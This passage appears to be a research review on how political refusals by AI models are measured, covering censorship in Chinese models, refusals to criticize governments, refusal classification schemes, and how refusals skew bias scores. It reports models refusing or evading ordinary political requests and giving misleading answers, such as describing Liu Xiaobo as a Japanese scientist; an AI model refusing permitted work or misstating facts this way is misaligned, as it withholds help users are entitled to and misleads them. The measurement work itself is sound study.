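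Timoneda concludes from the pizza results that restraint on politics is a choice, because every system adapted to its users when nothing was at stake. The results show that the systems can give opinions, but not that someone at each company decided where the opinions should stop. Raters who preferred balance on political subjects could have produced the same pattern without a rule. When AI systems supply the ratings, any written rule affects the behaviour even less directly.

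Over-refusal triggered by sensitive words cannot be the whole explanation. "Nazism" is at least as sensitive a word as "abortion", yet the six systems almost never declined to say Nazism was evil.

### Filters and national laws

Some refusals may come from a separate filter rather than from the model. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), cited by Timoneda, found that Google's consumer chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. General caution about Putin can't explain that difference. A filter that Google applied to Russian-language questions could explain it, but so could training that affected the two languages unevenly.

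Models can refuse political questions without filters, however. Timoneda ran Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek locally instead of through their developers' services, so Gemma's refusals on abortion must come mainly from the model itself.

Laws can also require companies to restrict what their models say. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit material that incites separatism or undermines national unity. Companies must complete a security assessment before offering the public a service that could shape opinion, and regulators check how models respond to politically sensitive questions.

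In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They counted as refusals only missing replies and short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of them, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

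Pan and Xu considered other explanations for the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. Models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between the two groups, which suggests that the gap doesn't come only from the Chinese text the models learned from. The two groups were also much closer on 30 less sensitive questions, where a larger difference would be expected if Chinese models were simply less capable or built for a different market.

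Release dates also fit the legal explanation, since ChatGLM came out before the rules took effect and had a low refusal rate. But one early model is little evidence, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the low rate. They do not claim to have shown that the law caused the refusals.

The Chinese models sometimes avoided a subject without refusing to answer. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. A refusal rate would not count that answer. Political caution can also affect answers to lifestyle questions. DeepSeek would not give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

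Chinese law probably doesn't explain refusals on abortion, since DeepSeek V4 Flash declined to take a side about as often as Mistral's French model did. On Catalan independence, a separatist cause, DeepSeek took positions more often than any other system except GPT-5.5.

### Requests to criticize governments

Refusals may be associated with a country's laws even when those laws apply to neither the user nor the developer. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten models from six developers for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It sent all the requests in English from Australia in March 2026, each about a leader or institution in one of ten places. Five of these places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while the other five, including the United States,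 Britain and Taiwan, do not.

When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34 percent of requests for the restrictive places and 14 percent for the permissive ones. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a president had done a good job, they refused 41 percent for each group. The Oversight Board counted any response that did not do the specific task as a refusal, including a balanced answer without a yes or no.

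Withholding an opinion and refusing a political task are separate behaviours. For example, Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick but was among the models most reluctant to give opinions. Llama 4 Maverick almost never withheld an opinion but refused 30 percent of requests for critical material about restrictive places. The Oversight Board thinks developers' choices probably explain most of the refusals to give opinions, because most models behaved consistently whichever country the question was about. It also notes that Google had not announced any training for Gemini comparable to Anthropic's work on even-handedness.

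The evidence on flyers and limericks is harder to interpret. Some replies cited local law, as when Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy in declining to criticize the king. But as the Oversight Board warns, a model's stated reason is not a reliable account of why it refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make flyers about President Erdoğan of Turkey, saying it could not target any political figure, regardless of country, yet it made all five requested flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

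Refusals also did not closely match local law. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 percent for the other four permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro made every flyer requested about Erdoğan, although Turkey was in the restrictive group. The models may have learned which governments are sensitive subjects from what people write about them, which would not match the law exactly. Concern for protesters' safety, which several refusals mentioned, may also be a reason. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, but it ruled out the cloud companies' optional content filters, which it had switched off.

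### Political pressure in the United States

American policy has focused on ideological slant more than on forbidden subjects. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives companies that want government contracts a reason to keep their models from taking sides, but a model can stay neutral without refusing to discuss politics.

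The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* links Claude's training to political demands of this kind. The timing suggests these demands are at most part of the explanation, because Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, more than a year before the order.

A newer proposal concerns facts rather than opinions. According to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sought comments in July 2026 on a draft policy statement. The draft targets companies that secretly train models to distort answers to factual questions for ideological reasons. It came too late to have shaped the models that Timoneda and the Oversight Board tested.

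### Taking the politics out of a prompt

The most direct way to test whether political content causes refusals is to remove it from the prompts and see what changes. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* with 3,600 Politically Sensitive Prompts. Half came from tweets that the platform had removed or governments had asked it to withhold. The other half were adapted to other countries from prompts about subjects that are sensitive in China, such as protests in Hong Kong. A language model rewrote the material to make each request explicit.

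For each prompt, GPT-4o then extracted the underlying topics and put them into a fixed question: "Can you answer questions about …?" Yadav and colleagues gave both versions to seven models and used GPT-4o to classify the replies. Their refusal rate counts only complete refusals, as a share of all usable replies. It leaves out partial refusals, in which a model objects but helps anyway. They also calculated the share of refusals that disappeared:

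1 − (refusal rate on topic-only prompts ÷ refusal rate on original prompts)

For GPT-4o this is 1 − 7.0/37.4, or 81 percent. The table gives all figures in percent.

| Model | Refusals, original prompts | Refusals, topic-only prompts | Share that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 26.7 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7 | 4.8 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 7.0 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 0.9 | 97 |
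| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8 | 11.8 | 54 |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0 | 2.2 | 90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5 | 7.0 | 66 |

Yadav and colleagues call the refusals that remain censorship, because the new question is harmless. By their own measure, censorship accounts for 46 percent of refusals by DeepSeek R1 and 42 percent by Llama 3.1 8B, although they conclude that it accounts for most refusals by both models.

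The drop is difficult to attribute to politics because the new wording removes much more than political content. One original prompt asks for evidence that Erdoğan lied to Western Muslims and an explanation of why he is a liability. A topic-only version would ask whether the model can answer questions about Erdoğan and Muslims in the West. That question is still political, but it contains no accusation, and a model can answer it with just "yes". The results show that naming a political topic seldom triggers a complete refusal, and that what the user wants done with the topic matters more. This is further evidence that sensitive words are not the main cause of refusals.

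Llama 3.1 8B gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 87 percent of the topic-only prompts, so its rate of 26.7 percent describes only the remaining 13 percent. Llama 3.3 70B almost stopped refusing outright, but its partial refusals rose from 9 to 20 percent of replies.

Yadav and colleagues also tried removing political information from the model itself while leaving the prompts unchanged. They compared the model's internal representations of political prompts with those of prompts about cultural taboos, then erased the information that distinguished the two. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the original prompts fell from 63 to 15 percent, and OLMo 7B's from 21 to 9 percent. Because the prompts stayed the same, this is stronger evidence that political content itself contributes to refusals. But these results cover only two small models, both much older than the assistants in Timoneda's experiment,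 and the edit may have damaged more than the political information. A separate safety model stopped working altogether after the same edit.

Neither method used lifestyle questions. The prompts about taboos were deliberately harmful, so the comparison was between political requests and other risky ones. That comparison does not explain why the same model would decline to give a view on abortion but give one on pizza.

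## How a response comes to be counted as a refusal

Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 refused 85 percent of the time when asked about abortion. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, found that the same model refused 0.7 percent of political writing requests. Both figures can be accurate, because the researchers made different requests and counted different replies as refusals. Researchers also differ in how they detect refusals and in whether they count them by reply, conversation or topic. These choices help explain why published rates for 2026 run from 0.1 percent, for Mistral Large in the Swedish writing study, to 100 percent, for Gemma 4 on abortion.

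### What the user asks for

A user can ask an assistant for its own view, for information, or for an essay that defends one side. One would expect assistants to refuse to write such essays less often than they refuse to give their own views, because a developer can more easily attribute the argument in a requested essay to the user.

Bruinsma and colleagues combined 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. They requested each text in three versions, including one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. The six models refused 0.9 percent of the requests that produced a usable reply. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on Anthropic's pairs of political requests. GPT-5.5 refused 1 percent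 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3 percent.

Grok 4.3 took part in all three studies, as did some version of DeepSeek V4. The table gives their refusal rates in percent.

| Study | Request | What counted as a refusal | Grok 4.3 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timoneda | The assistant's own view on abortion | Any reply without a view of its own | 85 | 76 (Flash) |
| Phan and colleagues | Essays, stories, analysis and opinions on US politics | Declining the request | 10 | 7 (Pro) |
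| Bruinsma and colleagues | Texts on Swedish policy | Refusing or avoiding the request | 0.7 | 2.9 (Pro) |

The studies differ in subject, language and counting rule as well as in task, so the gap between 85 and 0.7 does not measure the effect of the task. The models' ranking also changes, with Grok refusing more often than DeepSeek in the first two studies and less often in the third.

Better evidence comes from changing the task while keeping the model and topics the same. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, with another language model playing the user. In half of the conversations, the user asked for the model's opinion and pressed harder over five turns. In the other half, the user argued about the topic for five turns and never asked what the model thought. Llama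 4 Maverick refused 29.8 percent of the conversations in which the user asked for its opinion, but no model refused more than about 1 percent of the debates. The model has little to decline when the user argues without asking for its opinion.

An average over several tasks can hide a difference of this size. Anthropic included questions about the model's own view ("would you support…"), requests for information ("what research backs up…") and requests for persuasive essays in its test, but published only one refusal rate for each model. Suppose the nine types of task in the test were equally common, and a model refused half of the opinion questions and nothing else. Its overall rate would be 0.5 ÷ 9, or 5.6 percent, close to the 5 percent Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1. The published figure therefore can't show whether that model was reluctant to give opinions.

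How firmly a prompt demands an answer can also affect how often a model refuses. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared prompts that required a reply in a set format with looser ones. On a task about offensive language, several models refused most often with the loosest wording, including Llama 2 13B, which refused 74 percent of the time. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the wording made almost no difference. The models are old, but the result is a reason to use equally strict prompts for political and lifestyle questions.

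### Sorting the replies

Suppose a user asks "Should abortion be legal?" and the assistant replies: "I don't have personal opinions. Some people put the life of the fetus first, and others put the woman's right to choose first." In a scheme with only two labels, answer and refusal, this reply counts as an answer if the test is whether the assistant engaged with the subject, but as a refusal if the test is whether it gave a view of its own.

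A finer scheme can give this kind of reply its own category. The table shows a five-category scheme applied to 100 invented replies to the same question.

| Category | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | "I can't discuss abortion." | 5 |
| Partial refusal | "I won't say whether it should be legal, but here is what the law allows." | 10 |
| Balanced answer with no view | The reply about the fetus and the right to choose | 50 |
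| Disclaimer followed by an answer | "People disagree about this, but I think it should be legal." | 15 |
| Answer | "Yes, it should be legal." | 20 |

The same replies give a refusal rate of 5 percent if a study counts only full refusals, 15 percent if it also counts partial ones, and 65 percent if it adds balanced answers, as Timoneda does. A study that treated every disclaimer as a sign of refusal would report 80 percent.

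A single figure in a study can cover replies from several of these categories. Gemma's 100 percent refusal rate on abortion includes the long summaries of both sides that it tended to give at first and the statements that the question has no objective answer that it gave when users pressed it. A narrower definition would count fewer of these replies as refusals.

Bruinsma and colleagues sorted the models' texts into six categories. Five run from text that only supports the proposal to text that opposes it, with "neutral/ambivalent" in the middle, and the sixth is refusal. OpenAI's model refused only 0.2 percent of all requests. But when the prompt did not say whether the proposal was a good or bad idea, at least half of the model's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals. If neutral texts counted as refusals, its refusal rate on those prompts would be at least 36 percent (half of 77,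 divided by 107).

That recount would be unfair to some of the texts, since a balanced policy analysis may be what the user requested. But one of the prompts asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a balanced essay only partly meets that request. A judge who sees only the reply can't tell whether a balanced text is a refusal, because that depends on the request.

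Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, deal with this by recording what a reply delivers separately from what it announces. Their scheme has three steps:

- A judge decides whether the reply delivers all, part or none of what the user requested. A reply that begins "I can't help" and then does the whole task counts as full compliance.
- If the reply delivers none of it, the judge records the stated reason. It may be a lack of ability, the developer's rules or the wrongness of the request, or the reply may give no reason.
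- The judge then notes whether the refusal is explicit or implied, and records other features such as an apology or useful material that the user didn't ask for.

Under these rules, the example reply about abortion gives the user none of the judgement they wanted. It gives inability as its reason, since "I don't have personal opinions" is a claim about what the assistant is, and it offers a summary instead. Describing the reply this way distinguishes it from "I can't discuss abortion" without treating it as an answer. However, Li and colleagues developed the scheme for harmful requests and did not test it on political ones.

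The word "partial" is especially confusing because papers define it differently. Li and colleagues use "partial compliance" for a reply that completes only part of the task. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses the same term for a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* uses "partial refusal" for a reply that does the task but adds a disclaimer or ethical warning. By that definition, an essay that opens with an apology is a partial refusal, but it counts as full compliance in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which tells the grader to ignore caveats, warnings and apologies.

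### Detecting a refusal

The simplest detector searches for phrases such as "I can't assist". It takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it misses balanced answers without such a phrase, and a filter that looks for "can't" with a straight apostrophe will miss the same word with a curly one. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias* used a keyword filter for the obvious cases and had the tested models classify the rest. The combined labels matched those of two human annotators well, averaging 92 percent on F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

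Phan and colleagues give an example that would be hard for any detector to classify. When asked to criticize Islam, GPT-5.5 replied that it couldn't help with a blanket attack on any religion, then offered a critique of blasphemy laws, theocratic government and extremist movements. Phan and colleagues label the opening a flat refusal. A keyword filter would probably count the whole reply as a refusal, while a judge following Li and colleagues' rules could find that the reply completed part of the task.

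LLM judges can read the whole reply, but they are less reliable on borderline cases. Li and colleagues compared a GPT-5.5 judge with human labels for 100 replies. In 95 of them, the judge agreed with the human labels on whether the reply delivered what the user requested. For the 77 replies that delivered none of what was requested, it agreed only 83 percent of the time on whether the reply had supplied a substantial alternative. A balanced summary in reply to a political question is one such alternative.

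The choice of judge also affects how many replies count as neutral. Nogueira and colleagues gave 300 conversations to four judges, which classified the model's last reply in each as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. All four judges chose the same label for 70 percent of the conversations, and at least three did for 91 percent. Grok 4.2 labeled 21 percent of the replies neutral, while the other three judges each labeled 10 to 13 percent neutral. In a study that counts neutral replies as refusals, switching judges could change the refusal rate by about 10 points.

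Judges agree far more when the task leaves less room for ambiguity. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models to choose between two actions in moral dilemmas and explain their decision in their own words. A judge recorded the choice, with separate labels for "no clear commitment" and for refusals on policy grounds. Judges from two developers agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies that both scored. A question about whether abortion should be legal allows many more intermediate answers than a choice between two actions.

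Graders' refusal scores can correlate strongly even when the graders disagree about how many replies are refusals. Anthropic's grader rates each reply on a five-point scale from compliance to unhelpful non-compliance, and a reply counts as a refusal if the grader gives the two worst ratings a combined probability above 0.5. Anthropic compared the overall refusal scores that different graders gave to the six models. The correlation was 0.91 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and 0.82 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Correlation measures only how similarly the graders order and space the models, so it would still be perfect if one grader found twice as many refusals as another in every model.

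Simple agreement can also mislead when refusals are rare. If a model refuses 3 percent of requests, a grader that never reports a refusal is right 97 percent of the time. Even-handedness scores have the same problem, because most pairs of replies pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of the pairs, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These figures imply that the two models would have agreed on about 82 percent of the pairs by chance.

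The disagreements matter because some concern the replies that are hardest to classify. For example, GPT-5 sometimes passed neutral-sounding replies as even-handed although they did not do the task. In the 250 prompts that Anthropic regraded, GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both sides received real help but one argument was noticeably stronger. A single even-handedness score can't show which of these errors occurred.

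An older method can record a model's opinions in a multiple-choice survey without reading its replies. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B" and "C" as its first token and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. But a model about to write "I cannot answer that" still assigns some probability to each letter, so the method can record an opinion even when the model would have declined to give one.

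*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared models' most probable first letter with their written answers on 414 questions about public issues from American surveys. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4 percent of the questions in its full replies, while the 70B version refused less than 10 percent. With the loosest instructions, the 7B model's most probable letter differed from its written answer 66 percent of the time, partly because of these refusals. On a knowledge test with correct answers, the 7B model also declined every question in a section on moral scenarios. First-token scores hid these refusals because they always recorded an answer.

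### Counting the refusals

After a judge has labelled every reply, researchers still have to choose whether to count refusals by conversation or by topic. Nogueira and colleagues had three simulated users ask each model about 38 topics, which produced 114 conversations per model. One user was undecided, one agreed with a claim and one disagreed. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 34 conversations, or 29.8 percent. But if a topic counts as refused only when the model refuses all three users, only 3 topics count, or 7.9 percent. The three were recreational cannabis, whether Jair Bolsonaro was a good president of Brazil, and whether his rival Lula is corrupt.

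A third rule, counting a topic as refused if the model refused any user, would give a still higher number. The three topics on which Llama refused every user account for 9 of the 34 refusals. The other 25 are on topics where it answered at least one user. Each of those topics can have at most two refusals, so the 25 cover at least 13 topics. Llama therefore refused at least one user on at least 16 of the 38 topics, or 42 percent.

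The gap between 7.9 and 29.8 percent also shows that the topic did not fully determine Llama's refusals. If Llama had refused conversations at random at the same overall rate, it would have refused all three users on about 1 topic in 38 (0.298³ is 2.6 percent). It did so on 3, which fits with Llama being more cautious on some topics, but the counts are too small to show much. Chance affects individual labels too. When Nogueira and colleagues reran 148 conversations with the same settings, the label changed in about a fifth of them.

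The number of refusals also depends on which reply researchers score. Nogueira and colleagues judged only the fifth reply, after the user had pressed repeatedly. Many models first replied that they had no opinions but gave one later, so counting first replies would probably have produced more refusals.

Researchers must also decide how to treat missing replies and second attempts. Bruinsma and colleagues received 1,720 blank replies from DeepSeek V4 Pro and excluded them. Counting them as refusals would raise the model's refusal rate from 2.9 to about 9.7 percent. That would probably be wrong, since all but one had reached the length limit, though some filters do block requests without explanation. *Framing the Narrative* gives refusal rates from a first pass, before its authors reran the refused prompts. At that stage, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of prompts and GPT-6 Luna refused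 2.4 percent. Reporting only the final data could make both models look more willing to answer.

### What a study needs to report

To compare refusals on abortion with refusals on pizza, a reader first needs the exact prompts, including any earlier conversation, the number of follow-up requests and any instruction to choose an option. Both topics should involve the same kind of request, because if a model is asked for an opinion on pizza but an essay on abortion, a difference in refusals could come from the task as well as the topic.

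The most useful result is the number of replies in each category for each topic. With separate counts for full refusals, partial refusals, balanced answers and answers with disclaimers, a reader can calculate a narrow or a broad refusal rate. A single average for "politics" is much less informative. In *Framing the Narrative*, the Llama models' refusals were concentrated on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine and were rare on climate, health care and gun control, so the average would depend on which subjects the researchers included.

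A study should also state whether it counts replies, conversations or topics, and how many blank, rerun or disputed replies it left out for each topic. Exclusions can affect one topic more than another, as they did with the disputed answers about pizza in Timoneda's experiment.

Researchers need to check the detector's labels on both kinds of question. Suppose a model gives no view in half of its replies about abortion and half of its replies about pizza, and the detector never labels an answer as a refusal. If it catches 95 percent of the evasions on abortion but only 60 percent on pizza, where evasions are often jokes, the study will report refusal rates of 47.5 and 30 percent. The 17.5-point gap would come entirely from the detector. Bruinsma and colleagues have set aside 540 replies for two human coders but have not finished that check.

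## How refusals and the mix of topics change a fairness score

Researchers have to decide how to count a model's refusals in a bias score. This choice matters most when a benchmark mixes political and lifestyle questions, because most refusals are then on the questions that could reveal a political lean. Two models whose political answers lean equally far can get very different scores, and a model with a stronger lean can score lower than a model with a weaker one.

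### Dropping, neutral scoring and separate reporting

Researchers usually drop refusals from the data, score them as neutral answers or report them as a separate result.

Questionnaire studies often drop refusals. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Political Compass Test in three languages and treated any reply that was not one of the four permitted numbers as missing. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, also excludes refusals, but a second analysis replaces each refusal with the most common answer to the same question. If the two analyses agree, the result probably does not depend on the exclusions.

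*Framing the Narrative* excluded a refused prompt only if five reruns also failed. If a model refuses a prompt 80 percent of the time, six attempts will produce at least one answer about 74 percent of the time, and that answer counts as much as an answer to a prompt the model never refuses.

Some studies exclude whole models or questions because of refusals, not just the refused replies. Barmettler removed the four models that refused over a quarter of the Swiss policy questionnaire, so the published averages cover only models that refused less often. Wightman and colleagues excluded from their main analysis the eight survey questions that at least one model always refused. These included the left-right scale, so one model's refusals removed an openly political question from the main results for all ten models.

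Neutral scoring puts each refusal at the midpoint of the scale, such as 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Timoneda explains that researchers do this because a model looks neutral when it declines to take a side and lists arguments for both. Similarly, every "unknown" answer pulls the BBQ score for short stories towards zero.

Separate reporting gives a refusal rate alongside the lean of the remaining answers, as Bruinsma and colleagues did for texts on Swedish policy.

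### A worked example

Suppose every answer has a lean between −1 (fully conservative) and +1 (fully liberal). For each topic, let

- *w* be the topic's share of the benchmark's questions,
- *r* be the share of those questions that the model refuses, and
- *b* be the conditional lean, which is the average lean of the answers the model does give.

The answers on a topic make up *w*(1 − *r*) of the whole benchmark. Neutral scoring adds up their lean across topics and counts every refusal as zero:

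Σ *w*(1 − *r*)*b*

Dropping refusals divides the same sum by the share of questions that the model answered:

Σ *w*(1 − *r*)*b* ÷ Σ *w*(1 − *r*)

A researcher can also keep each topic's original weight, however many questions the model refused:

Σ *wb*

Two hypothetical models have the same conditional lean, 0.4 on ideology questions and 0 on lifestyle questions. Both answer every lifestyle question, but Model A refuses 80 percent of ideology questions and Model B refuses 10 percent. If half the questions are about ideology, Model A scores 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 under neutral scoring. If refusals are dropped, it scores 0.04 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.07. The table shows both models' results for this benchmark and for one in which 10 percent of the questions are about ideology.

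| Share of ideology questions | Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Refusals scored as neutral | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 50 percent | Refusals dropped | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 50 percent | Fixed topic weights | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 percent | Refusals scored as neutral | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| 10 percent | Refusals dropped | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| 10 percent | Fixed topic weights | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With an even mix of questions, neutral scoring makes Model B look 4.5 times as biased as Model A, although the two lean equally far whenever they answer. Dropping refusals reduces the difference, but Model B still scores nearly three times as high because the remaining answers cover a different mix of topics for each model. Ideology makes up 47 percent of Model B's remaining answers but only 17 percent of Model A's, so most of Model A's score comes from questions about subjects like food and hobbies.

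If every question were about ideology, and the lean were the same across ideology topics, dropping refusals would give both models a score of 0.40. Counting refusals as neutral would still give them different scores, 0.08 and 0.36. Dropping refusals therefore causes this error only when a benchmark mixes topics that differ in both lean and refusal rate.

A model that leans further can also get a lower score. Suppose Model C refuses as often as Model A, but its political answers lean twice as far, at 0.8. On the evenly mixed benchmark, Model C scores 0.08 if refusals count as neutral and 0.13 if they are dropped. Both scores are lower than Model B's. With fixed topic weights, Model C scores 0.40, twice Model B's score.

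Refusals can also make a balanced set of answers look partisan. Suppose a benchmark is split evenly between abortion, where a model leans liberal (+0.4), and gun control, where it leans conservative (−0.4). If the model answers everything, it scores zero. If it then refuses 80 percent of the gun control questions, its score rises to 0.16 if refusals count as neutral and 0.27 if they are dropped, although its remaining answers have not changed. Aldahoul and colleagues found real models whose leans cancelled out across issues. Fixed topic weights would return the score to zero, which would describe the model's answers on the two topics, but users would still receive more liberal answers than conservative ones.

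### The effect of the topic mix

When the share of ideology questions falls from 50 to 10 percent, every score in the table falls by at least 80 percent. A developer could therefore make a model look fairer by testing it with a larger share of lifestyle questions. Fixed topic weights make the two models' scores comparable within one benchmark but not across benchmarks.

The type of prompt can change whether a model passes a fairness test, even if the model hardly ever refuses. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, asked a small Qwen model to write about people described as Christian or Muslim men or women. They used four kinds of prompt, including a story about someone's first week at work and a memo for a hiring manager. For each kind, they searched the replies for 12 words associated with stereotypes and recorded the rate for the group with the most matches. That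 rate was 23 percent for stories and 4 percent for memos. Under a rule that flags any rate above 5 percent, the model fails with stories and passes with memos.

Publishing the conditional lean for each topic avoids the problem. In the worked example, the lean is 0.4 for ideology and 0 for lifestyle, whatever the mix of topics, and readers can apply their own weights. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) generally recommends against averaging its eight fairness benchmarks, because each concerns a different context and depends on different values.

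### What fixed weights assume

Fixed topic weights rely on the assumption that a model's answers to the refused questions would have had the same average lean as the answers it gave. For Model A, the 20 percent of ideology questions it answered must therefore represent the other 80 percent. If its answers to the refused questions had no lean, Model A's average over all ideology questions would be 0.08 and its score on the evenly mixed benchmark would be 0.04, the same as under neutral scoring. If they had a lean of 0.8, its benchmark score would be 0.36. For Model B, the same two assumptions give benchmark scores of 0.18 and 0.22.

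The assumption is weakest when political considerations determine which questions a model answers. A model might answer an easy question about abortion after rape and refuse a harder one about late abortion, and its first answer would be weak evidence of how it would answer the second. If a model refuses every question on a topic, as Gemma 4 did on abortion, it has no conditional lean there, and no choice of weights can produce one.

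### Two versions of Grok with similar averages

Scoring refusals as neutral can make a model look centrist when it has mostly declined to answer. Timoneda tested two versions of Grok on abortion, using a scale from illegal (0) to legal (10). When refusals are scored at 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72, so both look centrist. But Grok 3 took a position in only 100 of its 750 answers and Grok 4.3 in 150, so at least 80 percent of the scores in each average are refusals.

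The table shows the average position for each kind of user, with the number of answers in brackets. GPT-5.5 was the only judge for this comparison.

| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 (34) | 4.4 (44) |
| Moderately liberal | 5.1 (44) | 5.1 (22) |
| Undecided | none (0) | 3.3 (10) |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 (20) | 3.6 (50) |
| Strongly conservative | 0.0 (2) | 0.8 (24) |

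When Grok 3 answered strongly liberal users, it favoured legal abortion in nearly all cases. Grok 4.3's answers to such users were slightly on the restrictive side of the midpoint. Both versions gave strongly conservative users answers that came close to supporting a total ban, although Grok 3 did so only twice.

Dropping the refusals makes the change more visible but also exaggerates it. Without them, the averages implied by these counts are 5.7 for Grok 3 and 3.6 for Grok 4.3, a difference of 2.2 points instead of 0.4. Part of that difference comes from which users received answers. Liberal users received 78 percent of Grok 3's answers but 44 percent of Grok 4.3's. If we weight the four groups that both versions answered equally, the averages are about 4.0 and 3.5, only 0.6 points apart.

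The 4.0 figure is rough because one of the four group averages used to calculate it comes from only two answers. Still, the calculation shows that the mix of users can distort an average in the same way the mix of topics can. The largest change between the versions, nearly five points among strongly liberal users, is visible only when the groups are reported separately.

Scoring refusals as neutral creates a different problem on settled topics, where the middle of the scale is not neutral. On Timoneda's climate scale, 10 is the scientific consensus. Gemma refused a little under half the time when the user was a sceptic, and its answers to strong sceptics averaged 9.5. With refusals scored at 5, that average would fall to about 7.5, not far above Grok 4.3's 6.8. Gemma would then look almost as accommodating to sceptics as Grok, which answered all of them and often played down climate change.

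### Abstention as a sign of fairness

Some researchers treat a high rate of abstention as a sign that a model is unbiased. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested this idea by making models choose between two people or statements without enough information to decide. One question was whether a school should hire Mary or James as a maths teacher. They then repeated the questions with a third option, "Prefer not to answer", and measured how unevenly the models split their remaining choices.

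In the main analysis, ten models answered gender questions from five existing benchmarks. On the BBQ questions, the models chose the neutral option between 80.5 and 99.7 percent of the time. Mistral's Ministral 3 chose it 85 percent of the time, but its other answers favoured the stereotype by 37 percentage points, compared with 33 points when it had to choose. BBQ's formula would multiply the 37 points by the 15 percent of questions on which the model made a choice, giving a low score of about 5.5.

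In another test, models were asked which sex was more likely to have made a toxic statement. Qwen 3.5 27B declined 84 percent of the time, but its remaining choices split about 82 to 18 between the sexes. Across models, Marcuzzi and colleagues found that the abstention rate poorly predicted how uneven the remaining choices were, and they conclude that abstention does not reliably indicate a lack of bias.

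Their broader claim that the neutral option has only a marginal effect on the remaining choices doesn't fit all of their results. On BBQ, the imbalance shrank in nine of the ten models, by between 6 and 29 points. This change is hard to interpret, because a model that can decline may answer different questions from one that must always choose. An increase in imbalance could mean the model declined the questions on which its preference was weakest.

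The study covers gender, race and religion but not political opinions, and all of its models have publicly available weights. It shows that the refusal rate isn't enough to determine whether a model that declines to discuss abortion has a hidden view, but it doesn't show that such a model has one.

### When the topic mix creates a gap between groups

In the earlier example of Catholics and Buddhists, suppose that 70 percent of a benchmark's questions about Catholics are political, compared with 10 percent of its questions about Buddhists. Suppose also that a model refuses 80 percent of political questions and no lifestyle questions, whichever group they mention. It then refuses 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of the questions about Catholics and 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent of the questions about Buddhists.

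In these totals, the model refuses questions about Catholics seven times as often as questions about the other group, but only because the two groups got different mixes of topics. With equal numbers of political and lifestyle questions, the model refuses 40 percent of the questions about each group.

Equal overall refusal rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose 75 percent of the questions about Catholics are political and the model refuses 20 percent of those, while 25 percent of the questions about Buddhists are political and it refuses 60 percent of those. If the model answers all the other questions, its overall refusal rate is 15 percent for both groups, although it is three times as likely to refuse a political question about Buddhists as one about Catholics.

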